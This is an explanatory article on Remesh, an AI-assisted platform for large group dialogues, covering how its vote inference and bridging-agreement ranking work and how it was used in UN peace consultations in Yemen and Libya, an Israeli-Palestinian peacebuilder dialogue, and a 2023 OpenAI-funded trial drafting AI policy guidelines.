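# Remesh: AI-assisted dialogue with large groups, in peace processes and AI governance

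## How a Remesh dialogue works

Remesh is a software platform that lets one moderator question hundreds or thousands of people at once. Participants answer in their own words, then vote on a sample of one another's answers, and a statistical model estimates how they would have voted on the rest. The company that sells the software calls such a session a collective dialogue. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) places such tools between the survey and the focus group, because they keep some of the richness of a focus group but reach more people and produce numbers, as a survey does. The United Nations has used Remesh in peace consultations, OpenAI funded a trial of it for writing AI policy, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs its Global Dialogues about AI on it.

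The idea dates from the fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012, when Andrew Konya, then a doctoral student in computational physics at Kent State University in Ohio, was talking over Skype with friends on both sides. According to a company history (Remesh, 2021), the talks convinced them that neither government's actions represented its people, and one friend jokingly challenged Konya to write software that could do so. Konya built a prototype in 2013 at HacKSU, a hackathon at the university. Kent State University's *Andrew Konya, BS ’10, PhD candidate* says that a flash poll lasting about a minute produced each message from the group. FreshWater Cleveland reported that Aaron Slodov, a former Google engineer, teamed up with Konya after the hackathon. The GovLab (2014), a research centre on governance, announced a demonstration and described the platform as one on which a whole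 nation could speak with one voice.

The founders could not raise enough money for that ambition, so they turned to market research around 2015, and the company has stayed in that business. Remesh's *Our Approach* lists applications under two headings, market research and employee research, with entries such as package testing, advertising and staff benefits. The company also counts people in government among its users.

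### One question, from prompt to result

Before a session, the moderator writes a discussion guide, which is the planned sequence of messages, polls and open questions. Messages and polls work as they would in any survey tool. An open question starts a "collective response process", a term used in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023). Konya wrote that paper with three researchers from outside the company, and it remains the fullest public description of the method.

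Everyone first types one answer. In a live session, people have the first 80% of the allotted time to do this, then the platform submits whatever they have written and moves them on to voting. In an agreement vote, participants mark "agree" or "disagree" on one answer from someone else. In a pair-choice vote, they pick the better of two answers. The platform draws the answers at random, and Remesh's *Hidden Insights* reports that each person judges eight to ten for agreement. When a moderator asks an open question about personal experience, where agreement makes little sense, participants can skip the voting and sort their own answers into categories instead.

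Remesh's *Percent Agree*, a page of the company's user documentation, describes agreement votes as an absolute baseline and pair choices as a relative signal. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government used to consult the public about Uber, has participants mark statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", without pair choices. These votes show how many people accept a statement but don't distinguish lukewarm consent from enthusiasm. All Our Ideas uses only pair choices, which produce a ranking, but most people may still dislike the top item, only a little less than the rest. Remesh collects both kinds of vote, which requires more work from each participant. Polis also gives participants a single prompt for the whole conversation, while a Remesh moderator can ask a series of questions and follow up on the answers.

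When voting closes, the moderator sees common topics, a short list of representative answers, and a table with a row for each answer and a column for each demographic group. Konya and colleagues reproduce one of these tables from a session in which 273 people said how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. The answer that it should rely on sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization had 55% agreement overall, with 61% among religious participants and 49% among the rest.

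Participants see less than the moderator does. In a live session, they learn what share of the group agreed with their own answer, and they can read the representative answers and see how much of the group agreed with each. The round takes a few minutes, after which the moderator can continue with the discussion guide or leave it to pursue something unexpected.

Asynchronous sessions, which Remesh sells under the name Flex, lose most of that exchange. Participants come and go at their own pace, the discussion guide runs as written, and they see neither how much others agreed with their answer nor the representative set. A moderator can change a question partway through, but only later arrivals get the new version. Voting also changes, with each participant evaluating answers from the people who came before, as Konya and colleagues explain. If the platform applies that rule strictly, early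 answers collect votes until the session ends and the last person's answer gets none, so any percentage shown beside it must come from the model.

### Choosing the representative answers

A list ranked by agreement tends to favour answers that everybody can live with. Remesh's *Highlights*, another documentation page, explains the alternative, a representative set, using the example of food for a party. Six people love sushi, five love Thai curry, neither group will eat the other's dish, and all eleven will put up with cheese pizza. Ranked by agreement, pizza comes first with 100%, sushi second with 55% and curry last with 45%. If only the top two dishes were bought, the curry lovers would be left with pizza. The representative set should contain sushi and curry, each with the number of people who like it best.

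According to Remesh, the software finds that set by first assigning every participant to the answer they are estimated to like most. It then deletes the answer with the lowest overall agreement, moves that answer's supporters to their next favourite, and repeats until about ten answers are left. This rule does not produce the result in the company's own example. Curry has the lowest agreement, so it would be deleted first, and the host would order pizza and sushi. Deleting the answer with the fewest people assigned to it would give the intended result, since pizza is nobody's favourite. Either the documentation simplifies the algorithm or the algorithm protects minority favourites less well than the example suggests. Konya and colleagues describe only the goal, a small subset in which each participant has at least one answer they prefer to nearly all others.

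Remesh also uses language models to suggest better wordings for questions, simulate a session so that a moderator can rehearse, group similar answers, and summarise both the representative answers to a question and the dialogue as a whole. Customers can switch the generative features off. The model writes the summary from the representative answers, not the full set, so the summary omits anything the selection left out.

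### Estimating the votes nobody cast

The percentages come from a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each answer. Most of its cells are empty, so a model trained on the votes people cast fills them in. This step is called elicitation inference, and nearly every number a moderator sees depends on it.

Suppose 300 people each write one answer and cast 15 votes, and each vote fills one cell of the matrix. The matrix has 300 × 300 = 90,000 cells, and the 4,500 votes fill one in 20 of them. With 1,000 people and 1,000 answers, the matrix has a million cells, and the 15,000 votes fill about one in 67.

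Each answer gets too few votes for a simple count to give meaningful percentages, so a model has to use information from other answers and other people. In both sessions an answer gets 15 votes on average, because every new participant casts 15 votes but also adds an answer to vote on. A simple tally of 15 votes has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, and recruiting more people does not reduce it. For a demographic group that makes up a quarter of the session, the tally includes only about four votes. The numbers were similar in the real policy trials of 2023, where each run collected around 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or some 20 per answer.

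The usual tool for this is a latent factor model, the family of methods that online shops and streaming services use for recommendations. It describes each person and each item by a few numbers, which it learns from the observed votes. X's Community Notes, a system in which users rate fact-checking notes, relies on a simple version:

predicted vote = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here m is a constant, i_u measures how readily user u approves of notes in general, and i_n measures how well note n does with everyone. The last term captures users' tastes. If a note has a factor of 0.3, the prediction rises by 0.3 for a user whose factor is 1 and falls by 0.3 for a user whose factor is −1. The factor has no preset meaning. It might turn out to track party politics, or something without an obvious name.

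Such a model works poorly when an answer has few votes, since it has little data from which to learn that answer's numbers. A language model can help by using the answers' text, because two answers that mean the same thing should attract the same people, even if hardly anyone has voted on one of them. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUMP, a model that combines the two approaches so that what it learns in one session or language can carry over to another. By 2023, Remesh's main model also combined the two approaches.

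The 2022 paper's headline result concerns data efficiency, which it defines as NK/n for N people, K answers and n votes. This is the number of cells per vote in the example above. The abstract calls it surprising that this ratio grows in proportion to n, but the growth follows from the definition if everyone writes one answer and casts a fixed number of votes, v. Then K = N and n = vN, so the ratio is N²/vN = N/v, which equals n/v². Data efficiency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a program that filled the empty cells by tossing a coin would have the same ratio. It would be more useful to know whether the estimates stay equally accurate as the crowd grows and v stays fixed. The abstract asserts that the number of votes needed per person remains constant, and "needed" implies some standard of accuracy, but it gives no figure for that standard.

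*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a secondhand figure, saying that STUMP "reportedly" reaches an accuracy of 75 to 80%, but it gives no test set or baseline. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if three-quarters of all votes in a session were agreements, a model that always predicted "agree" would score 75%.

To turn estimated votes into the percentage on the screen, the software gives each participant a score for each answer, above zero for agreement and below zero for disagreement. Pair choices raise or lower these scores. The percentage is the number of people whose score is above zero divided by the number who took part in the question. A score barely above zero counts as much as a large one, so the percentage does not show how certain the estimates are. In the vaccine table, the answer that an AI should avoid the topic and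 leave it to professionals has 55%, the same as the answer about relying on official sources. The table would look the same whether people found both acceptable or the model had too little data to separate them.

Goldberg and colleagues, including Konya, consider vote inference unfinished. They call for a way to calculate a margin of error for results that include inferred votes, and for an open data set for comparing methods. They also warn that participants may feel disenfranchised when a model votes on their behalf, and that synthetic input could enable manipulation. They still see a case for inference because, when people can vote as often as they like, the most motivated groups cast the most votes and bias a simple count.

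### Bridging agreement and the case against it

Once every group has a percentage for every answer, an analyst can look for answers that hold up across groups. The measure that Konya and colleagues use is bridging agreement, the lowest agreement found in any of a chosen set of groups. If a_ij is the agreement of group j with answer i, and there are N groups, then

b_i = min(a_i1, ..., a_iN)

If 60% of one group and 58% of another support an answer, its bridging agreement is 58%, the lower of the two figures. An answer with 90% and 40% support scores only 40% and ranks below it, even though, with groups of equal size, it has more supporters overall (65% against 59%). The analyst picks the groups for this measure beforehand, such as age bands or political parties, whereas Polis derives its groups from the way people vote.

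Revel, a computer scientist, and Pénigaud, a political theorist, object to what people may read into such results. Their paper, since retitled *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, first criticizes the "will matrix", which *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a representation of the will of humanity. The matrix has a row for every human and a column for every item describing some possible future. Revel and Pénigaud's paper argues that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedure used to find it. A poll, a Polis map and a Remesh table each produce a different picture, and each may be reasonable and responsive to what people think, but none records a will that already existed. Revel and Pénigaud would use the results as a compass to help a public explore its own views, and they reject using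 them to make binding decisions.

The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Konya, Turan and colleagues call their construct "at best, an approximation of some perhaps unknowable ideal", and they take no position on the right way to turn a matrix into a decision. But they do want the most powerful institutions and AI systems to act on the signal, rather than only use it as a compass.

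The second part of the objection is that bridging agreement can favor statements with little support. In one example, 100 Republicans all support their party's platform, 100 Democrats all support theirs, and the only agreement between the parties is that one Republican and one Democrat share a view on a side issue. Each platform has 100% support in one group and none in the other, so its bridging agreement is zero. The side issue has 1% support in each group and a bridging agreement of 1%, so it ranks first as the statement that best represents all 200 people, although only two support it. A minimum level of support would exclude this case, and anyone who looked at the percentage beside the statement would notice the problem. Milder cases are harder to catch. In another of Revel and Pénigaud's examples, a statement with 30% and 35% support outranks one with 80% and 10%, although it lacks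 a majority in either party. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* adds that researchers have paid less attention to whether rankings of online comments keep different groups represented than to whether they improve the conversation.

Konya and colleagues had seen part of this problem. In an appendix to their 2023 paper they note that bridging agreement ignores the size of the groups and depends entirely on the least agreeable one, and they offer an adjustable metric:

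R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij / Σ_j w_ij, with w_ij = exp(α(b_i − a_ij)) × s_j^β

This is a weighted average of the groups' agreement, where s_j is the share of the population in group j. The parameter α controls how far the average leans towards the most reluctant group. At zero it does not lean at all. As α rises, groups with more agreement than the minimum lose weight, until only the minimum counts. For the two answers above, with equal groups, the effect looks like this:

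| α | Answer with 90% and 40% | Answer with 60% and 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| 1 | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| very large | 40.0% | 58.0% |

The order flips at an α of about 1.

The other parameter, β, controls how much a group's size affects its weight. If α is zero and the 90% group makes up four-fifths of the population, the first answer scores 80% with β at 1, which weights each group by its size. It scores 65% with β at 0, which weights the two groups equally. As a compromise, a β of one-half weights groups by the square root of their size. This gives small groups some extra weight, and the answer scores 73%.

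The metric can rank the party platforms above the two-person consensus. With equal groups, the side issue scores 1% at any α, while a party platform scores 50% at α = 0 and stays above 1% until α reaches about 4.6. But somebody has to choose α and the groups to include, and different choices will rank different answers first from the same vote matrix. Konya and colleagues used plain bridging agreement in their own trials, and they regard the right metric as an open question whose answer may vary with the situation.

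## United Nations and other peace consultations, from 2020

Very few people take part in peace talks. In Libya in 2020, ten officers, five from each side, negotiated a ceasefire, and 75 delegates discussed the country's political future. Stephanie Williams, the American diplomat who led the UN's mediation there, pointed out in CSIS's *UN Mediation in Libya*, a 2021 interview, that nobody had elected those 75 and that six million other Libyans thought they should take part too. War makes it hard to consult everyone else. In Yemen, according to Kufus (2026), *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*, anyone who travels between government and non-government areas has to pass several checkpoints, and a large meeting needs official approval, security and money that organisers rarely have.

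Jordan Bilich, Michael Varga, Daanish Masood and Andrew Konya proposed a way round this in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (2019). IRCAI (2021), a research centre under UNESCO, lists the paper among the publications on the method behind the UN's consultations. As Altiok summarises the claim in *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, large digital dialogues could help parties sign agreements sooner without making the process less inclusive. Altiok, a doctoral student in peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, considers the evidence for such benefits thin. Two of the paper's four writers had a stake in the proposal, since Konya co-founded Remesh and Masood went on to lead the project at the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs.

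### Yemen, June 2020

Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy for Yemen, led the first active UN mediation to use Remesh. His office had been preparing an online event for months when Covid-19 stopped most face-to-face meetings. On 8 and 9 June 2020, over 500 Yemenis took part in three hours of live discussion. The discussion was in Yemeni Arabic dialect, according to *AI & Peacemaking*, an undated project description.

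*UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (OSESGY, 2020) gives the fullest account of who took part. Yemeni and international NGOs picked participants from political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society organisations. Most participants worked with civil society organisations, nearly 60% were under 41, and 30 to 35% were women. Only 57% lived in Yemen, mainly in Sana'a, Aden and Taiz.

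The questions covered a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and humanitarian and economic measures. Among participants, 95% agreed that the country needed a nationwide ceasefire to deal with the outbreak, and 85% considered resuming peace talks important and urgent. Agreement was highest, at 99%, on paying civil servants' salaries, which 76% ranked above every other economic or humanitarian measure. Near-unanimous answers like these are of little use to a mediator. It would help more to know which terms for paying the salaries people would accept, or what they would give up in return, but OSESGY reported no such findings.

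OSESGY also did not separate poll results from votes on participants' own answers. One finding was that 62% agreed with the statement "Yemen is suffering from two viruses: the war and Corona", which reads like something a participant wrote. If so, the model probably estimated most of the votes behind the 62% figure.

Two participants gave their impressions in OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, valued the anonymity, which he thought let people talk freely, but his connection was so slow that he had to keep refreshing the page. Muna Luqman, who founded a humanitarian organisation, liked the event and found the mix of people representative. She had reason to judge it favourably, because she co-founded the Women Solidarity Network, one of the groups that helped run the consultation. But she left most of the open questions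 unanswered because the platform moved on before she could finish, even though she describes herself as a fast typist. If others had the same trouble, the event lost many of the open-ended answers that were supposed to set it apart from an ordinary poll.

### Libya and the ceasefire

The UN Support Mission in Libya held its first dialogue on 16 October 2020. UNSMIL reported that about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30, from all regions and from abroad, took part for two hours. The mission wanted their views before a youth track of the talks opened two days later. The vast majority agreed that the conflict had no military solution and saw foreign intervention as its main driver. When the moderator asked what would happen if the current efforts failed, the most common answer was "war".

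Williams then hosted dialogues herself. Libya Herald's *UNSMIL launches Libyan Political Dialogue Forum interactive platform* (2020) reported an open invitation to register on a new website and join her online on 30 October. By January she was asking participants specific political questions. According to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), 76% wanted national elections on 24 December 2021, and 69% wanted a unified interim executive before then.

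*Using Artificial Intelligence in Peacemaking: The Libya Experience*, a 2021 conference paper by Masood, Konya, Colin Irwin and Martin Wählisch, describes these dialogues. Here too, people from the UN and Remesh were writing about their own work.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues note that the two sides in Libya reached a ceasefire agreement a week after the first dialogue, and they offer Libya as a case of an institution aligning its decisions with the public's will. Enterprise, an Egyptian business newsletter, went further, saying in its summary of a Washington Post report that the UN presented the dialogue responses at the ceasefire negotiations as mass public opinion.

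The dates are right, but the move toward a ceasefire was well under way before any young Libyan logged in. In her interview with CSIS, Williams traced it to Turkey's intervention, which helped the Tripoli government push General Haftar's forces out of western Libya and left the two sides in a stalemate. The fighting stopped in June. In September both military delegations asked the UN for a meeting, and Egypt hosted a preliminary one at the end of that month. UNSMIL (2020) announced on 10 October that talks would resume, and UNSMIL's *The 4th Round of the Libyan Joint Military Committee Talks* (2020) dates the start of the decisive round to 19 October. The delegations signed on the morning of 23 October, as Williams (2020) told reporters in *Acting Special Representative of the Secretary-General for Libya, Stephanie Williams Opening Remarks*. By Williams's account, the officers arrived ready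 for a deal and the Libyans drafted the documents themselves. She did not mention the dialogues in this part of her account, and she said they began at the end of October, after the signing.

The young Libyans' answers may still have reached the officers and encouraged them. But the published accounts from the UN and Remesh mention no clause that changed after the results arrived and no negotiator who said the results had changed a decision, either of which would be evidence of influence.

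There is better evidence that the dialogues were useful in the political talks. Williams told CSIS that she took the January percentages to Libya's politicians and told them to produce a framework for the elections. Arab News' *Libyan election hopefuls told they hold nation’s future in their hands* reported that she also cited the dialogue in public. In *Peace in the Digital Age*, Puig Larrauri (2025), who advises the UN on technology in mediation, also credits the dialogues with helping to put pressure on the political class, but warns that AI summaries miss much of the human side of deliberation.

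But the results supported a plan that already existed. The election date was set before the January dialogue, and the military leaders had told Williams in October that they wanted a united executive and elections. She said she also used their words to press the politicians, so it is hard to tell how much the public's percentages added to that pressure. Libya did not hold the elections in December 2021.

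In Costa's *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya* (2025), an interview about digital violence, Williams said she also wanted to use the dialogues to counter false stories on social media, such as the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood cared about elections. The dialogues trended online, and Enterprise reported that a Libyan news channel broadcast them live. A mediator can use a large majority to rebut a false story even if she learns nothing new from it.

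Better information about public opinion may also help a negotiation less than the 2019 proposal assumed. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2023), in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures*, studied dialogues in Yemen and Libya that used other digital tools. They argue that the parties often disagree about values and about what the conflict means, so more data does not necessarily bring them closer and can deepen a deadlock. All three had worked with CMI, the Finnish peacemaking organisation that ran those dialogues.

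The UN planned to use the software next in Iraq, among other countries, according to Enterprise. Konya, Turan and colleagues list Iraq among the places where the UN had used it by 2023, but they give no results.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, 2024

The most detailed record of a dialogue on Remesh during a war comes from outside the UN. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, looked for common ground among its own members from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Konya works for Remesh, another of the paper's seven authors works for the Alliance, and the other five are at universities.

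The organisers divided participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not identify fully with either of the others. Each group held its own dialogue before a joint one. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers thought the side with more power should bear that risk. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one.

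In the separate dialogues, each group listed "red lines", which were things it would not do and things it would not accept from the other side. These matched better than many had expected. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The Israeli Jewish group also would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and people reviewing the results feared that this would rule out any discussion of why it had happened. The reviewers settled on a distinction between justifying the attack as morally right and explaining what had caused it.

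Every dialogue followed the same steps. After participants answered and voted, the team selected answers with high bridging agreement. They added others that scored well on a version of the Community Notes model, in case a wrong estimate for one small subgroup had excluded them. A GPT-4 model then extracted the distinct ideas and wrote a clear statement of each, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Native speakers checked the drafts, and representatives of each side reviewed them. Finally, participants rated every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the whole set, so the final percentages are based only on votes people cast, not on a model's estimates.

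The joint dialogue ran in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English, with machine translation of each answer as it came in. It produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region:

| Audience | Rank | Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | 1 | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | 2 | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
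| World leaders | 3 | International fund towards a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| World leaders | 4 | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| World leaders | 5 | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Residents | 1 | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | 2 | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Residents | 3 | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
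| Residents | 4 | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Residents | 5 | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

The ceasefire demand ranked far ahead of the other four. The team gave each demand one point for every first place, half a point for every second place, a third of a point for every third place and so on, then averaged the scores within each group and across the three groups. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, and no other demand scored above 0.33. A score of 0.88 means that at least 76% of participants, averaged across the groups, put the ceasefire first.

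Konya and colleagues say that the results do not represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. The participants were peacebuilders who chose to take part, and they are likely to agree on a ceasefire more readily than other people in their communities. The groups were also small. About 120 people were divided into three groups, so the smallest had at most 40 members, and each member accounted for at least 2.5 percentage points of its results. The team withheld separate figures for each side, in case somebody used them to stir up division, and published only the joint statements meant for outsiders. That may well have been prudent, but it means readers cannot tell how many topics produced no agreement.

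There was no comparison group either, so it is unknown whether skilled facilitators without the software would have produced a similar list. The clearest gain was in time. Konya and colleagues estimate that the language model cut the drafting of joint statements, which can take months of negotiation in such settings, to a few hours. They concede that ranking by agreement favours bland statements. One of the most concrete items, ending the occupation and settlement expansion, had the lowest agreement of the ten. The Alliance put the five demands into a joint letter for its advocacy work, and Konya and colleagues report no response from any government.

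### Objections from peace researchers

Online consultations leave out people who are not online. Preliminary findings from Altiok's interviews with participants in the Yemen and Libya dialogues, presented in April 2023, were that the tools made the effects of digital divides worse. Wählisch and Kufus, both former UN staff, accept this risk in *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025), but reply that the UN studied internet access and likely reach before each dialogue. They recommend mixing online and offline formats. With Remesh, organisers can also leave a live session open for a few days afterwards, as the Alliance did. These measures help people with poor connections, but studying internet access does not by itself help people who have none.

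Language can also exclude people. Hirblinger's *From Promise to Prospects* warns that language software works well in only a few languages, which makes speakers of other languages less visible in the analysis. To address this, the UN helped build Lisan, a collection of texts in Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic for training such software.

The UN and Remesh rely mainly on anonymity to keep participants safe. Williams told Costa that fake Facebook pages had shamed and threatened women delegates in Libya's political talks. One of the women withdrew. During those talks, in November 2020, gunmen killed the activist Hanan al-Barassi in Benghazi. People in the digital dialogues did not have to show their names, but Altiok still reports new privacy concerns and breaches of the "do no harm" principle. A platform can hide participants' names from each other while its operator holds data that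 could identify them. CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* therefore recommends that organisers use tools that do not track IP addresses and store only the personal data they need. It also warns that anonymity lets in "spoilers", people who want the talks to fail, and suggests verification, but stricter identity checks make participants less anonymous.

Self-selection is harder to fix. NGOs chose whom to invite in Yemen, and in Libya people could volunteer. Griffiths admitted at the time that digital consultations have limited reach and representation, but defended the Yemen one as a way to hear from people outside the UN's usual circles. That defence is only partly convincing, because most of the participants worked with civil society organisations. Konya, Turan and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody was paid, because participation was then voluntary. But unpaid volunteers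 tend to be people who already care about the subject and have time to spare. A better remedy, which Konya, Thorburn and colleagues suggest for future work in the region, is to draft statements online with a diverse group and then put them to representative samples by telephone and in person.

Whoever writes the discussion guide decides what people can agree about. Luqman thought that the UN had left out some questions that were more important, and Altiok sees the dialogues as repeating colonial relations between the global North and South. The 2024 project dealt with this problem best, because representatives of each side reviewed every question before participants saw it. OSESGY and UNSMIL do not mention such a review in their reports on the dialogues.

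Even a representative group asked good questions would have no power over the outcome. Luqman told OSESGY that the peace process was built around a deal between two parties, and that Yemenis did not feel anybody was really listening. Salaries, the subject of the 99% agreement, were still unpaid when she spoke. The UN promised only that the results would inform its mediation. According to Konya, Turan and colleagues, UN staff told participants in Libya at the outset who would see the results and what those people could do with them. CMI also asks organisers to show afterwards how contributions influenced the outcome. Hirblinger would involve the warring parties in reviewing the data, since they may otherwise see it as a threat to their role as representatives. Even after doing all this, a mediator may lack the authority to make the parties act on what the public wants.

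### A different tool in Yemen

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues counted more than 60 UN dialogues using Remesh by 2025. According to CMI's guidance, current in 2026, the UN has used the software in more than 20 contexts, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. CMI also used it for dialogues in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb. Wählisch and Kufus say the UN's partnership with Remesh lowered costs, but they note that relying on a commercial product limits what an organisation can change.

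For its next consultation in Yemen, CMI built a different tool, a WhatsApp chatbot. CMI had already helped senior figures from the main parties agree on a vision of the country in 2040 as a federal democratic republic, but few young people had taken part. Between January and March 2025, the chatbot asked 150 young Yemenis in 17 of the country's 21 governorates ten open questions about that vision. They could answer by text or voice message whenever they had a connection, and the bot waited for each answer before it asked the next question. About 60% of the answers were voice messages. Software transcribed and translated them, and Talk to the City, an open-source program, grouped the arguments by theme.

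This design avoids the problems that Baider and Luqman described in 2020. Kufus, who works for CMI, reports that 94% of participants completed all ten questions and that answers averaged 250 words. He found that 77% viewed the vision favourably, but opinion split almost evenly on whether reconciliation is possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helps, and whether democracy or stability should come first. These divisions are more useful for a mediator to know about than 99% support for paying salaries.

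The chatbot consultation had its own weaknesses. Party officials nominated the participants, which favoured politically connected young people, and Kufus acknowledges that rural Yemenis with poor connections were left out. Unlike on Remesh, participants did not vote on one another's answers, so the 77% rests on a reading of what people said, and the three even splits came from software that sorted their arguments. CMI staff checked the software's categories by hand and sent the final report to participants. The report also went to the parties behind the vision, who were to use it in planning how to carry out the vision.

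## The OpenAI-funded experiment of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people, release its code and report its findings by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and that a committee of company staff and outside experts chose the winners.

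One of the ten teams used Remesh. Konya built its AI tools, and designed and tested the process with Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame and Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool, a co-author of the 2021 paper on Libya. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation advised them. OpenAI had thanked Ovadya in its call for applications, which listed "Collective Response Systems", the subject of a paper by Ovadya, among its inspirations.

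### From public answers to a guideline

Konya and colleagues ran the same five-step process three times with the US public to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Medical advice was on OpenAI's list of suggested questions. The team chose vaccines as a hard test because the subject divides Americans by party.

In the first step, 250 to 300 people joined a collective dialogue. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and used quotas based on the census. The participants read about AI assistants and the topic, answered open questions about their experiences and the trade-offs involved, and then proposed what an assistant should do.

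In the second step, software turned the proposals into draft rules. It picked the answers with the highest bridging agreement across demographic groups, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, summarised them and wrote policy clauses. The drafting prompt included two sample clauses, one of which told the AI to keep its information accurate and well sourced. Good sourcing became a major theme of all three guidelines. Participants had also asked for it, so the sample may only have reinforced their request, but the team did not test the prompt without the sample.

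The software then gave each clause a justification score. It found the participant's answer that best supported the clause, had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the clause followed from that answer (the "entailment"), and multiplied the rating by the answer's bridging agreement. In the paper's example, the clause told the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. GPT-4 rated the entailment at 0.8 and the supporting answer had a bridging agreement of 0.6, so

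justification = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The score is useful for sorting a list, but it does not mean that 48% of people support the clause. At this stage people had voted only on the answer behind the clause, not on the clause itself. That answer applied to people who clearly intended to make a health decision, and it recommended reputable sources and a talk with a professional. The clause left out the condition and the advice to talk to a professional, and added links and peer-reviewed studies. An entailment of 0.8 looks high for a rule that differs this much from its evidence. The score also doesn't show which of the two multiplied numbers is low, because a clause that follows loosely (0.6) from a popular answer (0.8) gets the same 0.48.

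The software typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators kept 7 to 15 of them. They looked for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well justified, criteria that left them a lot of discretion. A facilitator who disliked a high-scoring clause could drop it as repetitive, and the published process has no rule to prevent this.

In the third step, experts whom the team found through its own contacts revised the draft. They included doctors, AI policy specialists, UN staff and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan talks on vaccines. The medical draft had mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors suggested ranking sources, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the team added this ranking as a clause. In the final vote, 64% supported it, the second-lowest figure among the 11 clauses in the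 medical guidelines.

In the fourth step, the team held a second dialogue with another 250 to 300 people, who read the revised draft, said what worried them about it and gave arguments for and against. The facilitators edited the text again and collected the most widely supported arguments into a "citizens' statement". In the fifth step, about 1,000 people read the final guidelines and the statement, then voted on each clause and on the guidelines as a whole. Because they voted directly, the final support figures do not depend on elicitation inference.

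Konya and colleagues list the facilitators' influence among the limitations of the process, and suggest reducing it through standard procedures, more automation and greater transparency. Besides selecting clauses, facilitators wrote the educational material and the questions, chose the experts, and decided how to act on everyone's feedback. The final vote gave some protection, since a guideline that badly misrepresented public opinion would probably have done poorly. But voters had no way of knowing which popular clauses the facilitators had left out.

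### Costs and support

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Recruitment cost | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Clauses in final guidelines | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest support in any group | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Each run took about two weeks. Konya and colleagues compare this with citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people meets to study an issue and make recommendations, and which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The saving is smaller than it appears, because the $9,544 to $12,000 covers only recruiting participants, not the software or the facilitators' and experts' time.

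To find the lowest figure in the table, the team compared 19 groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Republicans were the least favourable group on vaccines, at 72%, compared with 87% of Democrats. Each group had at least 100 members, so the margin of error for the smallest is around nine points either way. Small differences between groups are therefore unreliable, but this doesn't undermine the finding that most people in every group supported the guidelines.

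Many of the clauses would be hard to object to. One of the medical clauses, "If the situation is urgent & life-threatening, help the user immediately call emergency services", got 79% support. The clause in the vaccine guidelines that the AI should always suggest talking to a medical professional got 94%. Others favor one side, such as "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals, prioritize medical journals", which got 77%.

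The trials did not compare the guidelines with any alternative text. A page written by a few doctors in an afternoon, or by GPT-4 without any public input, might also have won 75% support. The results show that people accepted the guidelines, but it would take such a comparison to show that the dialogues made the guidelines more acceptable.

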